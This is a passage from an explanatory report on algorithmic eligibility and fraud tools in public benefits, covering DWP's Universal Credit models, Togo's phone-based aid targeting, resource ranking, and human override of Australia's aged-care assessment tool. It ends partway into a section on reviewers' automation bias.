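The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more worrying than the figure of 49 for people over 65, who made only 0.1 per cent of the requests and mostly cannot claim Universal Credit. The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, and staff upheld a much smaller share of the older group's flags. An honest applicant of 60 was therefore more than 2.8 times as likely to face a needless check as one of 40. The National Audit Office points out that claimants who are checked have to find and send additional evidence as well as wait.

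DWP regards a result as good if the rate at which the model flags a group and the rate at which staff uphold those flags are both higher or both lower than for the comparison group. This is a weak test because it ignores the size of the differences. DWP approved the result for couples only because the model flagged them slightly less often than single people, even though staff upheld flags on couples only a quarter as often. That gap is bigger than the one for people aged 55 to 65.

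The assessment covers only one characteristic protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the people whose requests the model flagged had answered DWP's optional questions about others, such as race and disability. DWP asks about illness separately when people claim, and its definition is wider than the legal definition of disability. In July 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent Parliament's Public Accounts Committee a newer assessment of the model's effectiveness, so the 2024-25 figures may no longer describe the model.

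### Why groups face unequal errors

Honest foreign nationals were more than twice as likely as honest British applicants to be flagged, even though staff upheld flags on UK and non-UK nationals about equally often. DWP looked at how many of the people it flagged deserved it, and one could argue from that measure that the model treats the two groups equally. But the measure doesn't show how likely an honest applicant is to be flagged.

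Suppose two groups each make 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong in the first group and 200 in the second. A model catches 70 per cent of the wrong claims in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. It also flags 700 correct claims in the first group and 140 in the second, so a person with a correct claim has a 7.8 per cent chance of being flagged in the first group and a 1.4 per cent chance in the second. This gap arises even though nobody has built prejudice into the model. As long as one group has a higher rate of wrong claims, the office cannot equalise the share of flags that are correct, the share of wrong claims caught and the risk to people with correct claims, unless the model never flags a correct claim or never catches a wrong one.

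So the office has to choose which inequality to accept. If a flag leads to a quick check, equal accuracy may be good enough. If it stops someone's income, the risk to honest people should count for more, because they lose money they are entitled to. The office could then use a higher cut-off for the first group and miss more of its wrong claims. Some people would call that unfair too, since two claimants with the same score would get different treatment. It may also be unlawful in some countries.

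Groups can also face different errors for reasons unrelated to how often their claims are wrong. Self-employed people have irregular incomes, which are harder to predict from a file. People who share phones or move frequently leave incomplete records. DWP counts every refusal as a correct flag, so if caseworkers treated foreigners more harshly, the model would appear right to flag more of them. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for detecting welfare fraud and then abandoned it.

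### Choosing whose benefit to review

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews are a much larger operation than its checks on advances. Reviewers go through existing Universal Credit claims, ask for evidence, interview the claimant and correct the payment. DWP began in February 2022 with seven reviewers. By January 2025 a contractor, TP, employed the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time reviewers in addition to DWP's own, though DWP staff make any decision about entitlement. Over a million claims had been reviewed by March 2025, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

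Until recently, DWP picked claims to review using rules about behaviour or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error. In 2026 it confirmed that it is testing a machine learning model to select them, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. This is probably one of the four models that the National Audit Office said were in development in 2025. DWP says the model only helps to select cases, its staff will make all decisions, and some of the selection criteria must stay secret. Its permanent secretary, Sarah Healey, said the department would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

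The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, objects that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. It also says that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants. The 2025 assessment of the advances model supports this for older people and foreign nationals but not for disabled people, at least if reported illness is a fair guide to disability. The model flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as others. The lab may have been referring to other tools.

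The 21 per cent figure is close to the National Audit Office's 20 per cent for 2024-25, when DWP had expected 24 per cent. The random sample that DWP tested for its statistics that year also had errors in 24 per cent of cases. At face value, DWP would have found errors slightly more often by choosing claims at random. DWP says the comparison is unfair because it looks for larger errors in the reviews but counts anything from 10p in the sample. That is reasonable, but it also means nobody can tell from these figures whether the selection works. DWP already reviews some claims at random, so it could compare those with the claims the model selects, using the same definition of error, and publish how much money was involved in each group.

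A review that finds nothing can still be justified. At 21 per cent, the rule allows a review as long as the burden on someone whose claim is correct is less than about 27 per cent of the benefit of finding a wrong one. A review that only checked existing records would easily meet this condition, but claimants get 14 days to provide evidence, often have to search for years-old documents, and risk losing their benefit, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*, which reports the lab's findings.

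Jed Meers, one of the lab's researchers, told the newspaper that most people will turn out to have received the right amount, but will face weeks of stress to prove it. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through a review. That is enough to show what can go wrong, but not how often. However, DWP reviewers can pause a review if the claimant is in hospital, and they phone first if they are worried about a claimant's welfare or ability to understand the process.

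DWP's estimates of savings from its counter-fraud work include cases where it suspects that someone closed a claim because DWP had started looking into it. Some of these people were surely cheating. Others may have been entitled to the money but given up, in which case DWP would be counting a wrongful exclusion as a saving.

Reviews can also find people who get too little, but DWP has put less effort into some causes of underpayment. The Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers* criticises DWP for focusing on claimants' errors in its work on root causes, even though it has more control over its own officials' errors. The committee also found that the amount people missed out on because they had not reported changes in their circumstances rose from £3.1 billion to about £3.7 billion in a year. Many of them were disabled people who had not told DWP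 that their condition had got worse. If DWP trained a model only to find overpayments, the model would not be designed to pick these people for review.

### Togo's phone and satellite targeting

Aid agencies in poor countries often have no claims to check when they start. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government set up Novissi, which sent emergency cash to people's mobile phones. The government wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household incomes, and door-to-door surveys would have been slow and could have spread the virus.

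Emily Aiken and colleagues, whose evaluation appeared in *Nature* in 2022, helped the government choose recipients in two steps. They first used satellite images and survey data to estimate which small districts were poorest. They then phoned a sample of mobile subscribers and asked about their household's consumption. They used the answers to train a model to estimate consumption from differences in how richer and poorer people used their phones, such as how they made calls and topped up their accounts. They applied the model to the other subscribers' records, and the programme paid people in the chosen districts whose estimated consumption fell below a cut-off.

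*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper about a different model for allocating aid, summarises the errors that Aiken and colleagues found. The first row of the table is a calculation for comparison. The programme aimed at the poorest 29 per cent, so a lottery that chose 29 per cent of people at random would miss 71 per cent of the poorest group.

| Method | Eligible people missed |
|---|---|
| Lottery | 71% |
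| Choosing by area, in the ways the government considered | 55–67% |
| Phone records, as used in rural Togo | 53% |
| Phone records, in a nationwide simulation | 50% |
| Fully calibrated proxy means test | about 37% |

In a group of 100 people, the programme as it ran would have paid about 14 of the 29 poorest and about 15 people who were better off, leaving 15 of the poorest with nothing. This is imprecise, but it was better than the alternatives Togo could use at the time. The advantage over choosing by area was 2 to 14 percentage points, depending on which version the government would have picked. The proxy means test would have missed far fewer people, but it needed a national register, which Togo did not have. A government with years to prepare can build one, so the case for phone records is strongest in a sudden emergency.

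The model may have excluded more people than these figures show, because it could not score people without phones, who are usually among the poorest. A real proxy means test in Togo would probably also have missed more than the 37 per cent found in a simulation of a fully calibrated test, because in real programmes people don't hear about the aid, fail to register or answer the questions wrongly. Nowak cites a 2020 review by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, all of which missed at least 44 per cent of the people they were meant to reach.

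When the budget is fixed, the cost of finding poor people also matters, because it reduces the money left to pay them. Suppose a programme has $1 million and makes as many payments as there are eligible people. If it uses phone records, at very little cost, 47 per cent of the money, or $470,000, reaches poor people. If a household survey costs $200,000 and the proxy means test then sends 63 per cent of the rest to poor people, they get $504,000. If the survey costs $300,000, they get only $441,000, which is less than they would get with phone records, even though the proxy means test is more accurate. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues returned to this question in 2025 with a cost-effectiveness comparison at national scale.

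### Ranking people when there is not enough

With a fixed budget, an agency usually sets the cut-off at the point where the money runs out. A household just below it may be as hungry as one that got help last year, when the agency had more to spend. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compared mathematically how two ways of sharing out scarce resources affect different groups as those resources shrink. Under strict ranking, everyone in the highest category gets help before anyone in the next. With weighted shares, each category gets a fixed part of the budget, so nobody's chance falls to zero because of their category.

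The disparity between two groups can look small or enormous depending on the measure. Suppose 40 per cent of one group and 1 per cent of another get a place in a shelter. The gap is 39 percentage points, and members of the first group are 40 times as likely to get a place. If a slightly larger budget adds one point to each rate, the gap is still 39 points but the ratio drops to about 20. A small budget cut that lowers both rates equally raises the ratio. Under strict ranking, if one group has hardly any members in the top category, the ratio can grow without limit as places become scarce, and an official who looks only at the gap in percentage points may not notice.

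Shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024 illustrate this. The example assumes that families would get housing before single adults and that there was enough for 5 per cent of people, or 468 places. Refugees were more likely than others to be in families. Under strict ranking, about 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of non-refugees would get housing, which made refugees' chances 26 per cent better, even though the ranking did not use refugee status. If families got 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, the difference would fall to 13 per cent.

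This example is milder than the paper's warning about explosive disparities, because both groups had plenty of families. It also leaves out the largest inequality, since single adults got nothing under strict ranking. With weighted shares, about 140 single adults would get a place and about 140 members of families would not. Whether that is better depends on how much worse homelessness is for a family than for a single adult, which can't be settled mathematically. Moon and Guha suggest that people judge their chances by comparing themselves with other groups, which is plausible, but they don't test this in their model. They don't reject ranking, and they accept that a lottery may be hard to defend when some people need help far more urgently than others.

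A lottery is easier to justify among people with nearly the same score. A model that misses half of the poorest people, as Togo's did, cannot reliably distinguish a household just above the cut-off from one just below it. An agency could guarantee help to those with the clearest need and draw lots among the borderline cases, so that each of them has a chance.

### Paying everyone

An agency can also avoid most of these errors by dropping the test. If everyone in a country, or every child or pensioner, gets the same payment, no model can wrongly classify someone as too rich to receive it. But much of the money then goes to people who do not need it.

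In the Togo example, suppose the budget is $290 for 100 people. Targeting by phone gives $10 each to about 14 of the poorest 29 people and nothing to the other 15. An equal split gives all 100 people $2.90. The poorest 29 together receive about $140 with targeting and $84 with an equal split, but the equal split leaves none of them out. If $10 is what it takes to keep someone fed and $2.90 makes little difference, targeting is better despite its errors. If even a small sum prevents the worst hunger, the equal split may be better. An agency with a fixed and very small budget will often have good reason to target.

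A government that can raise taxes can pay everyone and take the money back from richer people through the tax system, as Britain partly does with Child Benefit. An error then means that a well-off household loses some money at the end of the year, rather than a poor one going without food this week. The tax office also tends to have better information about high earners than a benefits office has about people with irregular work. But universal payments require higher taxes, which have their own economic costs, and voters may prefer to spend the money on something else.

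British error rates give some support to simpler benefits. According to the National Audit Office, DWP overpaid 0.2 per cent of its State Pension spending in 2025-26, compared with 8.5 per cent for Universal Credit and 10 per cent for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners. The State Pension depends on a person's contribution record, so it is not strictly universal, but DWP doesn't need to know about a pensioner's current earnings, savings or partner. The main reasons for Universal Credit overpayments in 2024-25 were that people had not fully declared these three things, and a payment that did not depend on them would avoid those errors. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of simplicity, because pensioners' circumstances change less than those of working-age people.

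Child Benefit is closer to a universal payment and has more errors than the State Pension. The National Audit Office reports overpayments of £270 million in 2024-25, or 2 per cent of spending. Most arose because parents did not tell HMRC that a teenager had left education or that the family had moved abroad. Even a universal benefit needs a rule about who it covers, and HMRC's wrongful suspensions came from trying to enforce one.

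After a flood or an earthquake, an agency could pay every household in the worst-hit district without first grading the damage to each roof from satellite images. Some families with undamaged houses would get money, but the agency could still send inspectors later to decide who needs a larger rebuilding grant. It would also have to take applications from outside the district, because a family whose house collapsed just outside it would otherwise get nothing.

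## What makes human oversight meaningful

A benefits office can use a model whose flags are mostly wrong, provided that a person catches the wrong ones before anyone loses money. DWP relies on this for Universal Credit advances, where probably no more than about 22 per cent of flags are right. Whether the review protects applicants depends on what the reviewer can see, what she is allowed to change and how long she has. An office could meet a bare requirement for "a human in the process" by having someone confirm every flag without checking it.

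The EDPS calls oversight *meaningful* when a person's involvement improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, and *effective* when it tangibly improves outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. An office can check whether outcomes have improved only after the system has run for a while, so before launch it needs a list of what the reviewer must have.

### Four conditions

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that oversight is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions:

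- *Causal power*: she can influence the system or its effects in the ways her task requires.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the system, its current state, the actions open to her and their consequences.
- *Self-control*: she can direct her own actions and keep her attention on the task.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to do what her role requires.

Suppose a system recommends refusing housing support to a widow because it counted wages her husband earned before he died. If the caseworker has only a "confirm" button, she can't correct the mistake even if she sees it. If she has an override button but sees only a name and the words "high risk", she can't find the mistake. Even with the button and the file, she may not take in what she reads at the end of a double shift. If her bonus depends on the number of refusals, she may understand the case and confirm anyway.

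On this view, oversight fails if any one condition fails, so an office cannot make up for a missing override with better training. Self-control often has to come first, because a reviewer who has a seizure may also lose the ability to act and to follow the case, while an alert reviewer can still lack power and knowledge. How much power and knowledge a reviewer needs depends on the context. A quick look that is enough for renewing a bus pass may be far too little for stopping a family's rent support.

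The four conditions may not always be sufficient. A careful reviewer with full authority may still miss a forged payslip. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she lacked epistemic access because she did not know about the forgery. But if every missed error counts afterwards as a lack of knowledge, nobody can tell in advance whether a reviewer meets the condition. The list works better as a minimum that an office can check before launch, with results measured separately once the system is in use.

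*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. It describes three ways of achieving this, each more demanding than the last. In a *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones unchanged, ideally so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

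To catch errors that its software doesn't flag, a benefits office has to review some of the cases that seem straightforward, as well as those the software passes to a caseworker. The software might pass on a file when a claimant's declared income conflicts with her tax record. The EDPS recommends this kind of alert but warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, because many cannot detect when a case exceeds their capabilities. Robodebt's averaging, for example, produced a definite debt from ordinary records, and nothing indicated that a person should check it.

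### Time, training and pressure

Time most often determines whether a reviewer can exercise her formal authority. Suppose a caseworker has a target of 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, which gives her seven and a half minutes for each. If it takes 20 minutes to read a file properly, she can read 22 and must approve the other 38 more or less unread, even though she has the same legal powers over all 60.

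Training affects both what operators know and how willing they are to use that knowledge. The EDPS observes that operators who feel unqualified tend to defer to a system that handles complex or specialised data. General software training would not help much with this. A caseworker on Robodebt needed to know that averaged earnings can be misleading. Knowing this, she could have recognised thousands of wrong debts, though she would still have needed permission to cancel them.

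Officials who are allowed to override a system may still fear the consequences of doing so, according to the EDPS, especially if the system's recommendation later proves correct. A caseworker who overrides the software and pays a fraudster has to explain herself, and can't blame the software as she could have if it had recommended the payment. An office can reduce this pressure by promising not to punish reasonable overrides, and by asking staff for their reasons in a sample of cases that includes both agreements and disagreements with the software.

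Even senior or expert overseers need the authority to intervene. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

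*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. If the work is stimulating, leaves people some autonomy and lets them see that their contribution matters, they are more likely to pay attention and want to do it well. Designers can make good intentions more likely, but they cannot prevent someone with a conflicting interest from doing the job badly. The argument comes from workshops and theory about work, so it supports redesigning a dull reviewing job but doesn't show how many more errors the reviewer would then catch.

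The conditions can also conflict. DWP hides the model's score from the staff who review flagged advances, which protects their independence but gives them less information. The EDPS would give operators a confidence score and a rationale for each output. Which is better depends on the task. A caseworker who decides a claim afresh from the evidence can do without the score, but somebody looking for patterns in the model's mistakes needs it. An office can give these tasks to different people. Gaube and colleagues recommend such a division, with some people correcting single results and others watching how the system behaves over days or weeks.

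### Data entry, sign-off and appeal

People do several other jobs around automated decisions that an agency may present as oversight.

A person who enters data influences the result but does not supervise it. If a nurse accurately records that a man can walk ten metres and the software gives him too little help, she could change the entry to get the result she thinks is right. But that would falsify his record, and the agency would lose the evidence that its rule was wrong. Correcting the input fixes only factual errors, while an override can also deal with a bad rule.

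Requiring a person to sign off on an automated decision gives her the formal last word, but she provides oversight only if she has enough information and time to find a reason to refuse, and if refusing has some effect. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that offices presume, as a precaution, that the system is deciding by itself and build the safeguards a fully automated system would need.

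An appeal officer can replace a decision, so she may have more power than anyone who reviews it before it takes effect. But she sees the case only after the decision has taken effect, and only if the claimant appeals. In the widow's case, a caseworker with an override could have prevented the refusal, while an appeal officer can only reverse it after some weeks of unpaid rent. An office also needs appeals because reviewers miss errors, but the number of successful appeals does not show that the office supervised the original decisions.

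### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes parts of meaningful human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that normally count. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities, or bodies acting for them, use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Point 5(d) covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical help, set priorities for dispatch, or triage emergency patients. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

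Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must make it possible for people to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output with too little checking;
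- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider.

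Together, Articles 14 and 26 cover power and knowledge well. If a vendor builds an override button and a benefits office forbids its staff to press it, the vendor may have complied with Article 14, but the office breaches Article 26 because it has given its overseers no authority. The Act is vaguer about time. It sets no minimum per case, though one could argue that a reviewer who has seven minutes for a file that needs 20 lacks the necessary support. The Act does not directly address intentions, which would be hard to check under any law.

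These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Until then, people have to rely on other protections, such as their rights under data protection law.

The Act also has a gap in coverage, because it applies only to systems that infer from their input how to generate an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it. The EDPS deliberately includes rule-based systems in its account of oversight. This makes more sense from the claimant's side, since a wrong debt harms the claimant just as much whether a formula or a neural network produced it.

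### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia is a clear test of the four conditions because its government removed one and left most of the others in place. The national Support at Home programme subsidises care for older people in their own homes, including cleaning, meals and equipment. Since November 2025, the level of funding has depended on the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that uses algorithms.

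A trained assessor visits or telephones the older person and records her health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification, and another assigns a priority category, which determines how long she waits. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the system, reports that the assessor still prepares the support plan and approves some services, but only within limits set by the software. *Aged care single assessment system*, by the national auditor (ANAO), describes the classification algorithm as rules-based. The tool might therefore fall outside the EU's AI Act even if it were used in Europe, although it does exactly what point 5(a) describes.

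The assessors have the most direct knowledge of the older person, and nothing suggests that they are inattentive or ill-intentioned, but they know much less about the tool. The health department published information about the classification algorithm only on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch, and it was still unclear then whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a UA.News summary of an article in The Guardian, reports that the department also had not verified that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications.

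The assessors gather the data, but the software makes the decision, and they have no causal power over the result. An assessor who believes that the funding level is clinically wrong cannot change it, so she is not an effective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' definition, however skilled she is.

### How the assessors lost the override

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the department's early guidance promised assessors an override, which the department removed before the tool went live. It emerged at a Senate hearing that the department had done this without consulting care providers or consumer groups. Expert commentators in Aged Care Insite say the government also acted against expert advice.

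The legal basis for the ban on overrides was unclear even to parliament. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, said he had looked for the ban and found it on page 37 of a user guide for the assessors' online portal. The Aged Care Rule that the guide cites doesn't mention overrides. Scarr sits on the Senate committee that examines such rules, and he said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidelines would bar assessors from overruling the tool. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, later concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. The two accounts are consistent, because an official needs a legal power to change a binding decision, and a rule that doesn't mention overrides doesn't give her one.

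The department had a lot of experience with asking the tool's questions, but it apparently never trialled the final arrangement, in which the answers determine the funding and the assessor cannot intervene. Liao reports that it came out at the same hearing that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25 that informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman responded that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

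### The case for consistency

The department argues that funding for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably. The argument is serious because two assessors may judge the same frail man differently, and a persuasive family may get more from a sympathetic assessor than a shy widow would. Overrides also cost money. Suppose a region has A$2 million a year and gives 100 people A$20,000 each. If assessors raise ten of them to A$30,000, the extra A$100,000 could have paid for five more people, whom the assessors don't see when they decide on an override.

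The tool guarantees only that people with the same answers get the same result. Two women might both need help with washing and still be able to walk to the kitchen, but one has had arthritis for years, while the other has motor neurone disease and may be unable to stand by winter. If the questionnaire doesn't capture the speed of decline, the tool will wrongly treat them alike. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly failed to flag people who were deteriorating fast as urgent.

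The questionnaire combines 11 separately validated tools. The commentators in Aged Care Insite point out that each has its own error rate and that these rates compound. If each tool were right 95 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 per cent of people. The risk of a wrong funding level is lower than this suggests, because an error in one tool need not change the final level. But no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to need, so nobody can say how much lower the risk is.

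An agency can also keep most of the consistency while allowing overrides. It could require a written reason for each override, have a colleague confirm expensive changes, and compare how often each assessor departs from the tool. If half the overrides concerned the same disease, the agency would learn where its rule was wrong without having to rely on complaints, as it must when overrides are banned.

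### Reviews, a Senate bill and an escalation route

An older person who disagrees with her classification can ask the department to review it. Liao counts 989 requests since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024-25 under the old system. If the 989 requests cover the seven months to early June, the monthly rate rose about tenfold. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June.

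| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Found to have no legal standing | 102 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Not accounted for in the published outcomes | 65 |

When the department ruled on the substance of a request for review, it changed the decision in 132 of 224 cases, or 59 per cent. That share is far too high, but it is not the tool's error rate, because people with the clearest grievances are the most likely to ask. Assuming assessments continued at the 2024-25 pace, fewer than 1 per cent of the people assessed asked for a review. Many of the others may have been content, or too ill or tired to object. The figures do show that the government accepts human correction of the tool's results, but only weeks or months later and only for people who apply. It does not let the assessor who was in the room correct them.

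Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate passed it on 2 July 2026, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, as Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports. It would also let anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they thought the result was wrong. The bill had not become law by late October, when the Ombudsman found that assessors still could not overturn the tool's results.

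The government chose a narrower remedy, letting assessors reopen a finished assessment and amend the answers. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* says sector experts regard this as a workaround. It lets assessors correct a wrong answer, but when every answer is correct and the funding level is still wrong, they can only leave the funding level as it is or enter something untrue.

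The government also announced an escalation route for complex cases, which lets assessors refer a result they believe is wrong to the department. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the promise of human intervention when a result is "clearly incorrect". A review route for exceptional circumstances is due to begin in January 2027. The assessor who met the woman with motor neurone disease would have to persuade an official who can change the result but has not met her, and the woman would have to wait for an answer. Whether this counts as meaningful oversight will depend on how many cases the department accepts as exceptional and how quickly it responds.

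### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced his investigation in April 2026 and published his report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. He said that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. This challenges the department's reason for the ban, which was consistency.

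His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Press reports that many results were "inappropriate" therefore rest on complaints and individual cases. Ageing Australia has collected more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but its members receive the funding that the tool allocates, and the examples do not show what share of all results are incorrect.

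The finding about the missing override holds whatever that number is. Even if the tool were wrong for only one person in 50, an assessor who recognised the mistake would have to leave it in place. The error rate does help determine whether overrides would be rare corrections or the government needs to redesign the tool. An independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027, could settle this by having several clinicians assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results, then comparing their assessments with those results. The clinicians' disagreements with one another would also show how much consistency the tool adds.

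The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations would change the law so that the officials who make assessment decisions could replace a result with their own decision when it is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation, which does not commit it to act, and pointed to its escalation route. The health and aged care ministers said they had heard that the system "isn't always getting it right" and had acted.

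In November a Senate committee went further than the government. Its interim report, which made 19 recommendations, called for an immediate change in the law to let humans intervene at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC story. Labor's senators are reserving their position until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027, so the tool could run for two years before parliament decides who may correct it.

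### Software that may grant but not refuse

The Senate's override would let an assessor raise a result but not lower it. An *asymmetric rule* extends this idea to the software itself, which may grant help or queue a case for a person but may not refuse anyone. DWP seems to handle Universal Credit advances roughly this way. The EU's Act does not make this distinction, since Annex III lists systems that grant benefits along with those that revoke them.

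The rule follows from the difference in harm. If wrongly refusing a family is nine times as bad as wrongly paying one, the office has more reason to spend its limited staff time on refusals. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a week, of which 50 are wrong. The software pays 800 immediately, including 20 of the wrong ones, and sends the other 200 to staff. Staff then read only a fifth of the files, and nobody loses money because of a score alone, but the office makes 20 mistaken payments a week, some of which it may recover.

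Meaningful human oversight might have prevented unlawful benefit cancellations in Australia. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which sets obligations for unemployed people on benefits, government agencies used automated processes to cancel income support. The Ombudsman found that cancellations under one section of the law were unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework*. The subtitle of his report, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, describes the problem. An official who had to decide each cancellation under the current law might have noticed that the software still followed the old one.

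The rule that only a person may refuse support is easy to evade unless it defines refusal broadly. The Integrated Assessment Tool can harm people by giving them a low funding level, even if it doesn't refuse them outright. The Medical Republic reports that some people were assessed as needing less support than they already received. To protect them, the rule would have to count a reduction, or an award below what the assessor thinks necessary, as a partial refusal.

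An asymmetric rule also works badly when supply is fixed. If an agency has 500 tents for 800 families, software that grants tents to 500 of them has in effect refused the other 300, even if it lists them as queued. The rule then protects nobody, and the agency has to defend how it ranked the families.

Requiring a person to sign every refusal may also tire the official who does this all day. She sees only the cases the software declined to approve, so she may come to expect something wrong with each one. The office could mix in some ordinary claims, as DWP does with its control group, so that being in the queue is not itself a reason for suspicion.

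### How a queue becomes a refusal

In the example above, the software queues 200 claims a week. If staff can decide only 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 1,300 claims after half a year. Someone who joins the queue at that point waits almost nine weeks. If 15 per cent of queued claims are wrong, about 1,100 of the people waiting are entitled to the money, even though the office can accurately report that its software has refused none of them.

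Older Australians can wait twice, once for an assessment and again for funding. In October 2025, shortly before the tool became mandatory, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. By 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for the level of help the government had already approved for them. The priority algorithm determines who among them waits longest. One family complained to the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

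Head Topics cites figures from earlier in 2026 showing that more than 6,400 people died while waiting for Support at Home funding. Many were very old or seriously ill, so some would have died just as soon with help, and the figure doesn't show how many deaths care might have delayed. But they spent their last months without the support the government had agreed they needed. SBS News reports that John Wilson and his wife used their part-pension to pay A$2,000 for a ramp and a rented fall monitor. He died in late April and his funding came through three weeks later, so the department's records show his case ending with an approval.

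An office can keep delay from becoming refusal in practice by setting a deadline for each queued case. If the deadline passes, the office could treat the claim as refused, which lets the claimant appeal, or pay provisionally until somebody decides. Provisional payment is the stronger protection. Even if an extra month's delay harms an entitled family no more than a wrong payment harms the office, withholding the money makes sense only if the claim is more likely to be invalid than valid, and in the example 85 per cent of the queued claims are valid. For home care, a provisional grant could start with something inexpensive and urgently needed, such as a fall alarm, and leave the full package for later.

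The deadline has to depend on what the person is waiting for. Four weeks may be tolerable for a wheelchair ramp but too long for someone who cannot buy food. The office also needs enough staff to meet the deadline, or provisional payments become the normal way of deciding claims. If 200 files arrive each week and a budget cut reduces the number staff can decide from 150 to 100, the backlog grows twice as fast, even though the software and the law have not changed.

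## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Even when an office gives its reviewers authority, information and enough time, it may not know whether they catch errors. Researchers have studied this more closely in child protection than in most public services, because some American counties record what the software recommended, what staff decided and what later happened to the child. The findings vary a lot. Hotline staff in Allegheny County often recognised wrong scores, while officials in Polish job centres changed fewer than one result in 100.

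### Good and bad reasons to agree

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily. In an *omission error*, a reviewer misses a problem that the system did not flag, for instance by closing a report about a starving child because the score is low. In a *commission error*, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, for instance by sending an investigator to a family whose high score came from someone else's record.

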